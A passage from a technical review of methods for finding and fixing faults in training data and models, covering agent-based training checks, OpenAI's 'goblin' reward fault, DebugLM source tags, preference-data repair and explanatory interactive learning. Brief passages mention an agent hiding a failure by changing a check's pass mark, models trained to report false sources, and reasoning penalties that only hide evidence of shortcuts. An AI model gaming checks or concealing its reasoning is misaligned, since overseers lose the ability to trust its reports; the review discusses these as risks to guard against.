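*Plumbline* (2026) describes a system for checking that the software that trains language models works correctly. An agent chooses which checks to run and proposes explanations for failures, but fixed rules determine whether a check has passed. A second agent reconstructs each finding from the raw records, and a human reviewer confirms it. The reviewer also approves the agent's plan and decides on every critical change, such as a fix that alters what a check tests, so an agent can't hide a failure by changing the pass mark.

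*Pioneer Agent* (2026) gives people a much smaller role. Its agent repairs small language models already in use. The agent groups a model's recorded failures by type and queries the model to confirm that a weakness is systematic. It then decides whether to add corrective examples to the existing training set or build a new one, retrains the model and checks the result. The corrected answers can come from a person or another language model. This loop is easier to justify for a small model, which a developer can retrain and test cheaply, than for a pretraining run that is impractical to repeat.

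### When the next model is already training

Even a correct diagnosis can come too late to help the next model. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and similar creatures unusually often. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175 per cent after that model's launch. The "Nerdy" personality, an optional writing style, accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but two-thirds of the mentions.

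The cause was a reward signal, a score used in training to rate the model's responses. It was higher for responses with creature metaphors. Gizmodo's *The goblins came back to haunt us* quotes OpenAI's explanation that later training can spread a habit like this, especially when developers reuse the model's outputs as fine-tuning or preference data. The fault is then in the data too, and removing the reward signal doesn't remove the copied outputs.

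OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes the repair, in which the company retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered out training data containing creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and its employees noticed the goblins again as soon as they began testing that model.

### Teaching a model to name its sources

Developers could trace a fault sooner if they recorded where each example came from and trained the model to output that source. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *DEBUGLM* with two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3. They gave each of five datasets its own tag. The datasets included medical advice, questions about fictitious authors and multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge.

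During training, each example appears in two forms. In the ordinary form, the model learns to answer the prompt. In the other, a debug marker precedes the prompt, and the model learns to give the same answer followed by the dataset's tag:

loss = ℓ(answer, given the prompt) + β · ℓ(answer and tag, given the debug marker and the prompt)

β sets how much weight the tagging gets. When a developer sees a bad answer, they can put the debug marker before the prompt and read the tag. Without the marker, users see only the answer.

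On held-out questions from the five datasets, both models named the right dataset about 96 per cent of the time. A separate classifier with about a billion parameters did slightly better, at 98 to 99 per cent, and required no change to the main model's training. The built-in tags had a clear advantage when the answer was a single letter, because outside methods had almost nothing to match against the training data. The tags also worked at a finer scale, with a separate one for each of 199 fictitious authors.

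However, the test measures whether the model recognises which dataset a question belongs to, not whether that dataset taught it the answer. Qwen 3 answered 77 per cent of the questions about dangerous knowledge correctly before this training and 78 per cent after it, yet it gave the right tag every time. If a developer deleted that dataset because of the tag, the model would probably keep nearly all of this knowledge. Mo and colleagues did not check this by retraining the models with a tagged dataset removed.

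They also trained the models to stop using a dataset on request. They put a randomly chosen tag after the debug marker, and the model learned to refuse if the tag matched the example's true source and to answer normally otherwise. A developer who finds a fault in the medical dataset can then block it by adding its tag to every prompt. In tests, the models refused nearly all questions from the blocked dataset and almost none from the others.

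Suppression is quick because it requires no retraining, but it leaves the fault in place. The parameters don't change, so anyone who runs the model without the added tag gets the same bad answers. If a few of the medical examples contain dangerous advice, blocking their dataset makes the model refuse to give the sound advice too, and the model still hasn't learned what it should have said. Suppression can limit the harm while the developers correct the data for the next training run.

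The method only works if developers add the tags before training, so it can't help with existing models. Mo and colleagues also don't know whether it would scale to millions of overlapping sources, and they warn that someone could train a model to report false sources.

### Repairing what annotators taught the model

Developers often train a chatbot on preference data, which annotators create by choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which responses people prefer and provides the reward signal for the chatbot. Each choice corrects an output, but the stored choices also form a training set, which can contain faults.

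In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns in people's choices between two responses without deciding beforehand what to look for. Their method turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and subtracts one list from the other. A small network called a sparse autoencoder describes the difference with 32 features, of which only about four are active for any pair. For each feature, a language model reads five pairs with high values and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". Another model applies the description to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the results match the feature's values better than chance.

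Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to the annotators' choices:

P(first response chosen) = σ(α + β · z + γ · d)

Here z is the feature's value and d is the difference in length between the two responses. The function σ turns the sum into a probability. A positive β means that annotators tended to choose responses with the feature, after allowing for a preference for longer or shorter responses.

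Across seven datasets, the features captured about two-thirds of what a reward model could predict about the choices. In 5,000 pairs where annotators had explained their choice, the explanation matched at least one active feature 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for randomly chosen inactive features.

The most worrying pattern was in LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots. Refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In pairs that scored high on this feature, one response correctly refused a toxic request while the other often produced unsafe content, and users overwhelmingly chose the unsafe one. Annotators for another dataset, HH-RLHF, preferred refusals of violent or illegal requests, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the model on contradictory preferences.

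To repair the LMArena data, Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in up to 1,000 pairs with the highest values of the refusal feature. A reward model with 3 billion parameters trained on the repaired data answered 46.2 per cent of the safety questions on a standard test correctly, up from 8.9 per cent with the original data. Guessing would score 25 per cent. Its results on other skills, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change noticeably. The researchers did not train a chatbot with this reward model, so we don't know how often such a chatbot would refuse harmless requests.

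In CINCER, a person judges each doubtful label, but here a person judges one feature and software then swaps a thousand labels. Many of the original labels were also correct, since the users did prefer the unsafe responses. The developer overrules these users because the model should behave differently from what they wanted.

It is important to read the examples before deciding that a feature is unwanted. In the Community Alignment dataset, mentioning sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The researchers found that sustainability was irrelevant to most of those prompts, though the result could be mistaken for hostility to environmental protection. Swapping the labels would have taught the model to mention sustainability anyway. Movva and colleagues also point out that the features correlate with people's choices but may not be the reason for them.

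Swapping labels also worked better than deletion for another fault. While training on preference data, OLMo 2 7B learned to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused. Goodfire's *Probe-based data attribution* reports that deleting the pairs flagged by a probe reduced this behaviour by 63 per cent, and swapping their labels reduced it by 78 per cent. Rewriting responses had a similar advantage over deletion in supervised fine-tuning.

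Ideally, developers would find such faults before training. Bergen and Lubana (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, ask whether a developer can inspect a preference dataset and decide, concept by concept, what the model may learn from it. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* presents this approach and reports accurate predictions of which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. The approach was developed on OLMo, whose training data and methods are public. Ai2, which makes OLMo, argues that this openness lets researchers test which training choice caused a change instead of guessing.

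### Five claims and the evidence for each

A tag, a text match and a successful repair support different conclusions. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five kinds of claim about training data.

| Question | Evidence it needs | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Which data contributed? | Attribution scores for a stated behaviour and a stated change to the data | Whether the same data would help in later training |
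| What might explain the contribution? | Inspection of the documents and comparison of rival explanations, such as topic, wording or source | Whether the model really depends on that property |
| Does the pattern hold for new cases? | Predictions tested on results that played no part in making them | Whether changing the data would have the predicted effect |
| Does a change to the data help? | A controlled comparison that also measures side effects | Whether the explanation was right and whether the change works elsewhere |
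| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account that links the data, the model's internal workings and its behaviour | Which data to choose next |

The LMArena experiment answers the fourth question for one dataset and one reward model, because the researchers compared training with and without the swapped labels. The repairs to 801-30B-A3B provide weaker evidence because other changes happened at the same time. A DebugLM tag doesn't answer even the first question, because it doesn't estimate what would happen if the data changed.

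The first and fourth questions can also have different answers for the same data. Text that taught a model basic arithmetic may have had great influence early in training but add little once the model can do arithmetic. More advanced text may have had little influence so far but become useful later. A developer who adds more of the most influential past examples could therefore waste much of the training budget.

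Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should instead identify properties of useful data that developers can turn into reusable filters. A ranking of documents applies to the run for which someone computed it, but a filter for a property can sort new data without further attribution. This is worthwhile only if the filter beats cheaper ways of choosing data, and they propose a test:

1. Researchers train a model on 10 billion tokens, use attribution to find a property that useful documents share, and build a filter for it.
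2. They apply the filter to a separate collection of 20 billion tokens and train a new 1-billion-parameter model on the 10 billion tokens it selects.
3. They train other models on data chosen by cheaper methods, such as quality classifiers or the perplexity of a small model.
4. They compare the models on tasks that played no part in the attribution, using at least three training runs per method.

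Every method gets the same total amount of computing, including what it uses to discover the property. If attribution used a fifth as much computing as the final training run, methods that need less computing could use that fifth to train on more data or try different mixtures. The proposal also suggests limiting human inspection to eight hours of an analyst's time.

The filter passes if it significantly improves the target ability over the best competitor, without lowering accuracy on other tasks by more than half a percentage point or worsening perplexity by more than 1 per cent. IF-Guide hasn't passed such a test, because its researchers reused the selected tokens on the same text and did not count the computation needed to find them. Matlin and colleagues have not run the comparison, but they would consider their position refuted at this scale if the filters failed to beat the best competitor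 for two different target abilities.

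## Correcting the model's explanations instead

A person can correct the reasons a model shows for a prediction without looking for the training examples behind its mistakes. The software still has to turn the correction into a change in the model. The explanation must also be accurate, because a person can't correct a reason that it doesn't show.

Teso and colleagues call Explanatory Debugging the first framework to build explanations into interactive machine learning. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, illustrate it with Alice, an engineer who wants her email program to sort her colleague Bob's messages about hockey into a "sports" folder and his messages about work into a "project" folder. If she only moves a hockey message into the sports folder, the program may learn that everything from Bob belongs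 there. The hockey season may be over before she has enough of his messages to train it properly. Explanatory Debugging lets her see which words the program uses and add "hockey" herself.

### Adjusting word weights in EluciDebug

Kulesza and colleagues built a program called EluciDebug to test the idea. Its classifier, naive Bayes, treats every word as separate evidence and gives each folder a score:

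score(folder) = P(folder) · P(word 1 | folder) · P(word 2 | folder) · …

P(folder) is the folder's share of all training messages. P(word | folder) measures how common the word is in that folder:

P(word | folder) = (F + p) / (total of F + p over all words)

F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's training messages. p is the number of imaginary occurrences added to that count, normally one, so that a single unseen word doesn't reduce the whole score to zero.

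Users see a bar for each word and can drag it up to raise p. Suppose the classifier uses ten words, which occur 90 times in the hockey messages, and two of those occurrences are "goalie". Its probability is (2 + 1)/(90 + 10), or 3 per cent. If Alice drags the bar to raise p from 1 to 9, the probability becomes (2 + 9)/(90 + 18), or about 10 per cent. Eight more real occurrences of "goalie" would have had the same effect, so in a classifier this simple, correcting a weight amounts to adding data. EluciDebug also adjusts p as Alice labels more messages, because the growing counts would otherwise outweigh her correction.

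EluciDebug's design follows a list of principles. Explanations should describe the real model rather than a simplified one and leave out nothing important, but they should not overwhelm the user. These aims conflict, so the researchers chose a simple classifier and limited it to 50 words. It starts with ten words, which did as well as 50 in their tests. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them easily. The program should always act on a correction and show even small effects, so EluciDebug marks predictions whose confidence has risen or fallen. In their overview, Teso and colleagues found no general method that satisfied all of these principles.

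Seventy-seven people with little or no programming experience tried the program for 30 minutes on messages about hockey and baseball. The classifier started with ten labelled messages, and another 1,185 were available to label. Forty people used EluciDebug, and the other 37 used a version without explanations that only let them label messages.

The EluciDebug group labelled 47 messages on average, against 182 in the other group. They also added about 35 words, removed 8 and adjusted 18. Each of their actions raised the F1 score about twice as much (0.34 against 0.16 percentage points). Their classifiers' final F1 score was 0.85, against 0.77 for the other group.

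These classifiers used only a short list of words. When Kulesza and colleagues retrained them on each person's labels with every word available, the label-only group's classifiers scored 0.94 and the EluciDebug group's scored 0.87. The label-only group had labelled almost four times as many messages, and it was never ahead after equal numbers of actions. But the EluciDebug group's 0.87 used none of its changes to the word list, and it was slightly higher than the 0.85 the group had reached with them. On this task, using every word seems to have helped at least as much as all the word corrections.

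The EluciDebug group also scored 52 per cent higher on a test of how the classifier worked, with 15.8 points out of 24 against 10.4. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from words with no obvious link to the topic. Part of the gain may reflect what people could read off a chart of important words, which only the EluciDebug group had in front of them during the test. Most people in both groups did not notice that folder size also affects the predictions.

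### The loop in explanatory interactive learning

EluciDebug depends on a classifier whose weights a person can understand. Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) extends the idea to neural networks, whose weights mean little to anyone. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, describe it as a loop:

1. The software selects an example, often one about which the model is uncertain.
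2. It shows the person the model's prediction and an explanation of it.
3. The person corrects the label, the explanation or both.
4. The software converts the correction into a form that training can use, and retrains the model.

The explanation is usually an input attribution, which scores parts of the input by their effect on the prediction. Three ways of computing these scores are common in this research:

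- LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in the husky study, changes or hides parts of the input at random and fits a simple weighted sum to the resulting predictions.
- An input gradient measures how much the output would change if one pixel changed slightly.
- Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of an image network to produce a coarser map of influential regions.

### CAIPI turns the correction into data

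Teso and Kersting (2019), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, designed CAIPI to work with any classifier and any of these explanations. The person supplies only the right label when the model's answer is wrong, and corrects the explanation when the answer is right but the reason is wrong. If the classifier calls a husky a wolf, the person therefore only changes the label. They can correct the explanation when the classifier recognises a wolf but the explanation highlights the snow around it.

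If the person marks that snow as irrelevant, CAIPI copies the photograph several times, changes the marked area in each copy and labels every copy "wolf". It can fill the area with random values, some other chosen value, or the same area from another wolf photograph. The last option wouldn't help here, because the other wolves also stand in snow. If the person marks three parts of an input and CAIPI makes five copies for each, the training set grows by 15 examples.

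CAIPI thus turns the correction of an explanation into training data, but the original photographs stay in the training set. The copies show wolves without snow, but none shows a husky in snow, so a network could learn to label a photograph "wolf" whenever it detects either a wolf or snow.

Teso and Kersting tested the copies on 70,000 pictures of clothing in ten classes. They added a small grey square to a random corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the shade of the square indicated the class, while in the test pictures it was random. Without corrections, a small network classified 48 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Adding one copy of every training picture, with the square randomised, raised this to 82 per cent, and adding five copies raised it to 86 per cent. The penalty on input gradients from Ross and colleagues reached 85 per cent. A program marked the square in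 every training picture without mistakes, so these are results for perfect feedback.

Corrections also work only if the model can express the right rule. In another test, the researchers trained two support vector machines on the tiny coloured images, where either the corners or the top row is enough to identify the class. These models separate classes with a weighted sum of features. Corrections had little effect on the model that spread its weights over many features, but they pushed the one that relied mostly on a few large weights clearly towards whichever rule the researchers chose.

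### The "right for the right reasons" loss

RRR, the method of Ross and colleagues, adds the penalty λ · Σ (A · g)² to the loss, where A picks out the pixels a person has marked as irrelevant and g is the gradient of the log-probabilities summed over all classes. Images without marks add nothing to the penalty, so a person can mark only some of them.

Adding up the classes has a useful effect. Take logistic regression with two classes, a weight w on the snow and a probability p for "wolf". The gradient of the sum is

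g = (1 − 2p) · w

When the classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.99, g is −0.98w, so the penalty is close to full strength. If the penalty used only the log-probability of "wolf", g would be (1 − p) · w, or 0.01w, and the squared penalty would be almost 10,000 times smaller. A confident classifier could then keep relying on snow with almost no penalty.

The loss penalises large gradients in irrelevant areas but doesn't reward them in relevant ones. Ross and colleagues decided against a reward because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient in a relevant area should be. The penalty's weight, λ, is also hard to choose. Usually one picks the value with the best accuracy on held-out data, but if the held-out wolves also stand in snow, a model that relies on snow will do well there. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ until the penalty and the ordinary loss are about equally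 large.

On handwritten digits with the same kind of grey square, their network classified only 55 per cent of the test images correctly. With the squares marked, its accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, matching the same network's accuracy on ordinary digits.

The paper also describes a version for cases where nobody knows what to mark. The software trains a model, marks the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and trains another model that has to use a different rule. After a few rounds, an expert compares the explanations and picks the model whose explanation makes the most sense. In the digit experiment, the second model already ignored the squares.

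### Influence functions inside the loss

Shao, Skryagin and colleagues (2021), in *Right for Better Reasons*, bring influence functions into the penalty. An input gradient shows how a pixel affects the finished model's answer. Their method, RBR, also considers how changing that pixel in a training image would change the model's parameters. Simplified, the penalty is

penalty = Σ (A · s · g)²

Here s is the pixel's influence on the parameters and g is the input gradient. The ordinary influence formula includes the inverse Hessian, which RBR omits to save computation.

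Data correction uses influence functions to find suspicious training examples for a person to check. RBR uses them only to change the strength of the penalty, and the person still marks pixels, so a mislabelled image of a husky elsewhere in the training set would go unnoticed.

Shao and colleagues report that RBR corrects a classifier in considerably less training time than input gradients alone and gives better explanations. When Friedrich and colleagues timed 50 passes through the digits, however, training took 96 seconds without correction, 492 with RRR and 1,009 with RBR. RBR may need fewer passes, but each takes about twice as long as with RRR.

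### A plant-disease classifier that relied on the background

Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied XIL to the scientific problem of distinguishing healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. On hyperspectral images, which record many wavelengths of light, a network reached 99 per cent balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two classes). This was suspiciously high for a difficult task, and Grad-CAM showed that the network relied on the agar, the gel under the leaf samples.

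The researchers then penalised the network for relying on the gel. They applied the RRR loss to the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. On ordinary test images, accuracy fell from 99 to 95 per cent, as expected when a network loses a shortcut that also works in the test set. To measure the benefit, they hid the gel by filling the background with an average colour.

| Test images | Without correction | With correction |
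|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background filled with the average of the background | 81% | 87% |
| Background filled with the average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With the last kind of filling, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing. The corrected network did better both times, but how much better depended heavily on how the researchers hid the gel. On ordinary colour photographs of the leaves, the correction did not fully stop the network from using the background.

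Explanation correction suited this problem because experts could identify irrelevant parts of an image more easily than relevant ones. About half of the infected samples had no visible symptoms, so even a plant scientist could not be sure which parts of those leaves the model should use, but could be sure that it should ignore the gel. Correcting the data would probably have meant growing and photographing new samples, because relabelling or deleting the existing ones would not have separated the gel from the disease.

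### No method won everywhere

Friedrich and colleagues compared six XIL methods on images of digits and clothing with grey squares, and on about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions. Some of the harmless lesions had coloured patches next to them, which a network could use to classify them as harmless. A program supplied all the feedback. The methods were CAIPI, RRR, RBR, a version of RRR that uses Grad-CAM instead of input gradients, CDEP and HINT. CDEP adds a penalty based on another kind of explanation, while HINT rewards a network for relying on the relevant area. The table gives accuracy on test images without the known confounder.

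| Method | Digits | Clothing | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| CAIPI | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |

RBR did best on the digits but worst on the skin lesions, where no method improved accuracy. HINT worked on the digits but had no effect on the clothing, probably because a network can rely on the relevant area and still use the square.

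The researchers also gave the methods faulty feedback. When the program marked only half of each square in the digit images, RRR gained 19.6 points, almost as much as with complete marks. CAIPI's gain fell from 20.0 points to 6.7, because its copies still contained the other half of the square. The program then marked a strip that contained neither the digit nor the square. This should have had little effect, but CDEP gained 17.8 points, nearly as much as with correct marks, so its improvement can't be due to what the person marks. RBR lost 22 points on average, and its results varied greatly between runs.

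CAIPI needed the most marked images, while a few dozen were enough for RRR. But CAIPI works with any type of model, has no λ to tune and only doubled the training time. Every method except CDEP and RBR could also repair a network that had already learned the shortcut, when the researchers switched on the correction after 50 passes of ordinary training.

### When the explanation is wrong

XIL depends on faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the model relies on. Ross and colleagues tested this by combining flower and breast tumour measurements so that a model could predict the class from either set. Their network relied partly on the flower measurements, and its accuracy fell from 92 to 81 per cent when they removed these from the test set. Input gradients revealed this reliance, but LIME highlighted only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so a doctor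 looking at its explanation would have found nothing to correct.

Ross and colleagues call input gradients "necessarily faithful" because they are computed directly from the model's function. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. If a classifier already gives "wolf" a probability near 1, slightly darkening one patch of snow may have no effect, while replacing all the snow with grass could change the prediction.

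Different explanations of the same network can also disagree. Friedrich and colleagues measured how much of the confounding area each explanation highlighted. On the digits, RRR reduced this share from 23 per cent to zero for input gradients, which it penalises, but only from 60 to 32 per cent for LIME. The network's accuracy had fully recovered on test images with random squares, so LIME probably exaggerated how much the network still used the squares. A user without such a test set would not know which explanation to believe.

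Even faithful explanations can mislead if the software shows them for the wrong examples. Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, call this narrative bias. They trained a classifier on artificial data with 25 small clusters of red points among blue ones. After about ten examples, it had detected only a few clusters and confidently predicted blue everywhere else. The software kept showing the user points near the detected clusters, where the classifier was uncertain. The classifier would soon predict these points well, so the user could conclude that it worked everywhere. The researchers suggest showing a summary of the whole model and letting the user choose the examples, though a summary takes more effort to understand.

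Explanations are also least useful at the start, when the model has learned very little. Teso and Kersting warn that these early explanations can draw the user's attention to irrelevant details, and suggest hiding them for the first few rounds.

A person may also correct one confounder and leave others. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that many methods can remove a shortcut only after someone has identified it. *MiMu* (2025) cites research in which reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others. Something similar may have happened with the skin lesions. After Friedrich and colleagues penalised the coloured patches, the explanations highlighted the dark corners of some photographs, which the researchers had not known to be a problem. The loop can at least reveal such faults, so a user could mark the corners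 in the next round.

### What a highlight leaves out

A highlighted area shows which part of a picture the model used but not which features of that part. Suppose every picture in one class contains a large grey cube, and the class should depend on the cube's shape. A network that has learned to detect grey objects and one that has learned to detect cubes will both highlight the cube, so both explanations will look right. If the user marks the cube as irrelevant, the penalty discourages the network from using the cube's shape as well as its colour.

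Concept-level correction tries to solve this by explaining predictions in terms of properties such as colour, shape and size. The user can then reject one property of an object and keep the others. Friedrich and colleagues cite Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting's *Right for the Right Concept* (2021) for such feedback, for example a rule that the model must never base a decision on the shape of a particular object. Teso and colleagues list it among the methods that add the correction as an extra loss term, much as RRR does for pixels.

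This requires a model that represents the scene using the right concepts. Colour and shape are simple to name, but a doctor might find it hard to list every property that matters in a skin lesion. If the list leaves out a property that the model has learned to use, the user can't reject that property.

### Better explanations without better behaviour

In the benchmark, the explanations for skin lesions improved but accuracy did not. Friedrich and colleagues take this as evidence that XIL is useful beyond accuracy. But their supplement also reports accuracy on test images in which the harmless lesions do have patches, and those results are less encouraging. A network that stops using the patches should lose some of its advantage on those images.

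| Method | Patch area highlighted (input gradients) | Patch area highlighted (Grad-CAM) | Accuracy with patches | Accuracy without patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 33% | 35% | 93.0% | 88.4% |
| RRR | 17% | 27% | 94.2% | 88.1% |
| RRR with Grad-CAM | 12% | 1% | 92.3% | 88.4% |

RRR halved the area highlighted by input gradients, but the difference in accuracy between the two test sets grew from 4.6 to 6.1 points. With Grad-CAM, the highlights almost disappeared from the patches, yet the difference only fell to 3.9 points. The test sets use different photographs of harmless lesions, so patches may not account for the whole difference. Still, a user who looked only at the Grad-CAM explanations would have thought the problem was solved.

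Language models can produce another kind of explanation, written reasoning, which is text generated before the answer. Software computes an input attribution from the model's parameters and a particular input, whereas written reasoning is part of the model's output. Training could therefore change what a model writes about shortcuts without changing whether it uses them. This makes penalising written reasoning closer to output correction than to the methods above. A penalty on input gradients at least limits how strongly small changes in the marked area can affect the answer, but a penalty on the text may only remove the words that would have revealed the fault.

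## Domain experts editing a dataset through a dashboard

Explanations can also describe the training data as a whole instead of a single prediction. A nurse who knows nothing about machine learning can see that a blood pressure of zero must be an error, while zero pregnancies is normal. *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024) presented a system that lets healthcare experts act on such knowledge. They edit the dataset by whole variables and ranges of values, rather than judging patients' records one at a time, and then retrain the model. The researchers later named this approach data-centric steering.

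### The dashboard and its controls

The model is a random forest that predicts whether a woman has type 2 diabetes. It was trained on the Pima Indians Diabetes dataset, which has records of 768 women over 21 from the Pima, a Native American people. Each record has eight variables: glucose, insulin, blood pressure, body mass index, skinfold thickness, age, number of pregnancies and a score for family history. The researchers chose this dataset for its faults, which include many impossible zeros and almost twice as many women without diabetes as with it.

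The dashboard shows the model's accuracy, the number of training records and the change since the last version. It can also show two kinds of explanation. Data explanations describe the training set:

- the percentage of extreme values in each variable
- a chart of how each variable's values are distributed
- a data quality score, which gives equal weight to problems such as outliers, duplicates and closely correlated variables.

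Two model explanations describe what the model has learned. The first ranks the variables by importance using SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the variables that contributed to it. The second is a short list of decision rules that approximate the model.

*An Explanatory Model Steering System for Collaboration between Domain Experts and AI* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert, 2024) describes two ways of editing the data. In manual editing, the user drops a variable or sets its lower and upper limits. In automated editing, the software lists the problems it has detected, explains each one and shows the data before and after a correction. The user only selects which problems to fix. After either kind of edit, the software retrains the model and updates the explanations.

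Setting a limit deletes every record outside it, while dropping a variable keeps every record but removes that variable from all of them. This matters for insulin, because 374 of the 768 women have a recorded value of zero. A lower limit just above zero would delete almost half the dataset. Dropping insulin would keep these women but discard the valid readings of the other 394. The manual controls can't fill in the missing values.

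### Three versions of the dashboard

For the quantitative study, Bhattacharya and colleagues recruited nurses, trainees, paramedics and healthcare assistants through the University of Maribor in Slovenia. Of the 70 people in the final analysis, 63 were under 30. One group of 25 saw only data explanations, another of 27 saw only model explanations, and a hybrid group of 18 saw both. Everyone could use both kinds of editing and had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy from 80 per cent to as high as they could.

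Effectiveness in the table is the share of a group's editing attempts that beat the original accuracy.

| | Data explanations | Model explanations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who improved accuracy | 59% | 40% | 89% |
| Effectiveness of manual editing | 0.64 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| Effectiveness of automated editing | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.59 |

The hybrid group's final accuracy was significantly higher than that of either other group. The difference between the other two groups was not significant. (Their percentages fit groups of 27 and 25 people, the reverse of the sizes in the paper, so one pair of numbers is probably swapped.)

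The hybrid group's lead may partly come from who finished the study. The researchers recruited 92 people and excluded 22 who left questions or tasks incomplete. They don't state how many people started in each group, but if the random assignment was roughly even, the hybrid group lost far more people than the others. Its members also rated the task as more demanding, so those who stayed may have been unusually persistent.

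The three groups did not differ significantly in trust, perceived understanding of the system, or tested understanding. Bhattacharya and colleagues conclude that the extra effort of reading both kinds of explanation did not harm trust or understanding, but with groups this small, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed. The results don't show a benefit either. Even so, *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023), a summary of the same studies, credits the hybrid dashboard with fostering trust and improving understanding.

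### Why explanations of the model gave little guidance

The researchers also interviewed 30 other healthcare experts, ten for each version of the dashboard. Sixteen of the 30 found model explanations insufficient on their own or hard to act on. Participants tended to judge a variable's importance from their own medical knowledge, so they learned little from a ranking with glucose at the top. One participant said the accuracy and explanations had changed after an edit, but they didn't understand why the accuracy was higher.

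In the plant-disease study, an explanation of the model was enough to reveal the fault, because the gel under the leaves obviously had nothing to do with the disease. In the diabetes dataset, all eight variables are medically sensible, but the faults are in their values, which an importance ranking doesn't show. The ranking can also mislead, since insulin may rank low because so many of its readings are missing rather than because it is a poor predictor of diabetes.

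Data explanations relate more directly to the decisions users make with the controls. A chart with a tall bar at zero shows the user which variable to look at and roughly where to set the limit. After the edit, the chart shows what has changed. Fourteen of the 30 participants said or implied that data explanations helped them understand the system after editing. The ten participants who saw only model explanations were less confident, and six of them worried that a wrong edit would lead to poor predictions.

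The model group still had some information about the data. The manual editing screen showed how each variable's distribution changed, and the automated one explained the problems it could correct. The study therefore measures what the dashboard adds to those screens. The model explanations seem to have helped too, since the hybrid group did better than the group with data explanations alone. Perhaps the ranking helped people decide which faulty variables were worth correcting.

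### Manual against automated editing

In all three EXMOS groups, manual editing worked better than automated editing, but participants chose when to use each. Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) compared the two directly in *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*. They recruited 74 healthcare experts through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and randomly assigned 37 to each kind of editing. Everyone saw both kinds of explanation and had 10 minutes to edit the same diabetes data, retraining the model as often as they liked. The model this time was a set of decision trees built with LightGBM.

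| | Manual editing | Automated editing |
|---|---|---|
| People who improved accuracy | 84% | 67% |
| Effectiveness | 0.71 | 0.51 |

The difference between 84 and 67 per cent is only about six people and could be due to chance. The comparison of final accuracy scores is stronger evidence. The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen manual editor had a higher score than a randomly chosen automated editor about 77 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. The paper shows the scores only in a plot and doesn't report an average gain, so it is hard to tell whether the difference would matter to a patient.

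Manual editing took significantly more clicks, but the number of retraining attempts and the time spent with the mouse over the controls did not differ significantly. Manual editors also had more options. They could choose among 255 combinations of the eight variables to keep, even before setting any limits, while automated editing offered a handful of fixed corrections. Manual editors may have done better because they could try more kinds of change, rather than because they knew more than the correction algorithms.

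Trust did not change significantly in either group, and the groups did not differ. People whose models became more accurate did not trust them significantly more. Scores on the test of understanding rose significantly among manual editors but not among automated editors. However, the two groups' gains did not differ significantly (p = 0.68), so the study doesn't show that manual editing teaches people more about the system than automated editing does.

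Participants' comments suggest that control can both increase and reduce trust. Some manual editors said trying out changes helped them understand the predictions, while one thought editing medical data directly was too risky. Some became sceptical after their edits made the model worse.

Bhattacharya (2024) summarised the experiment in *Towards Directive Explanations* before the 2025 paper was published. That summary lists further measures, including usability and satisfaction with the explanations, for which the 2025 paper reports no results.

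### What the accuracy score measured

Participants in both studies tried to raise a score shown on the dashboard. The score measures improvement fairly only if it is computed on patients whose data the edits could not affect and whose results did not guide the editing.

The score in EXMOS was accuracy on a test set, which is a better measure than accuracy on the training data. But Bhattacharya and colleagues do not state whether a limit deleted records from the training set alone or from the test set as well. If it deleted test records too, accuracy could rise without any prediction changing. Suppose a model is right about 120 of the 150 women in a test set, or 80 per cent. If a user sets limits that remove 30 women, and the model was right about only 15 of them, it is now right about 105 of the remaining 120, or 87.5 per cent. For the 2025 comparison, Bhattacharya and colleagues do not state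 which data they used to measure accuracy after editing.

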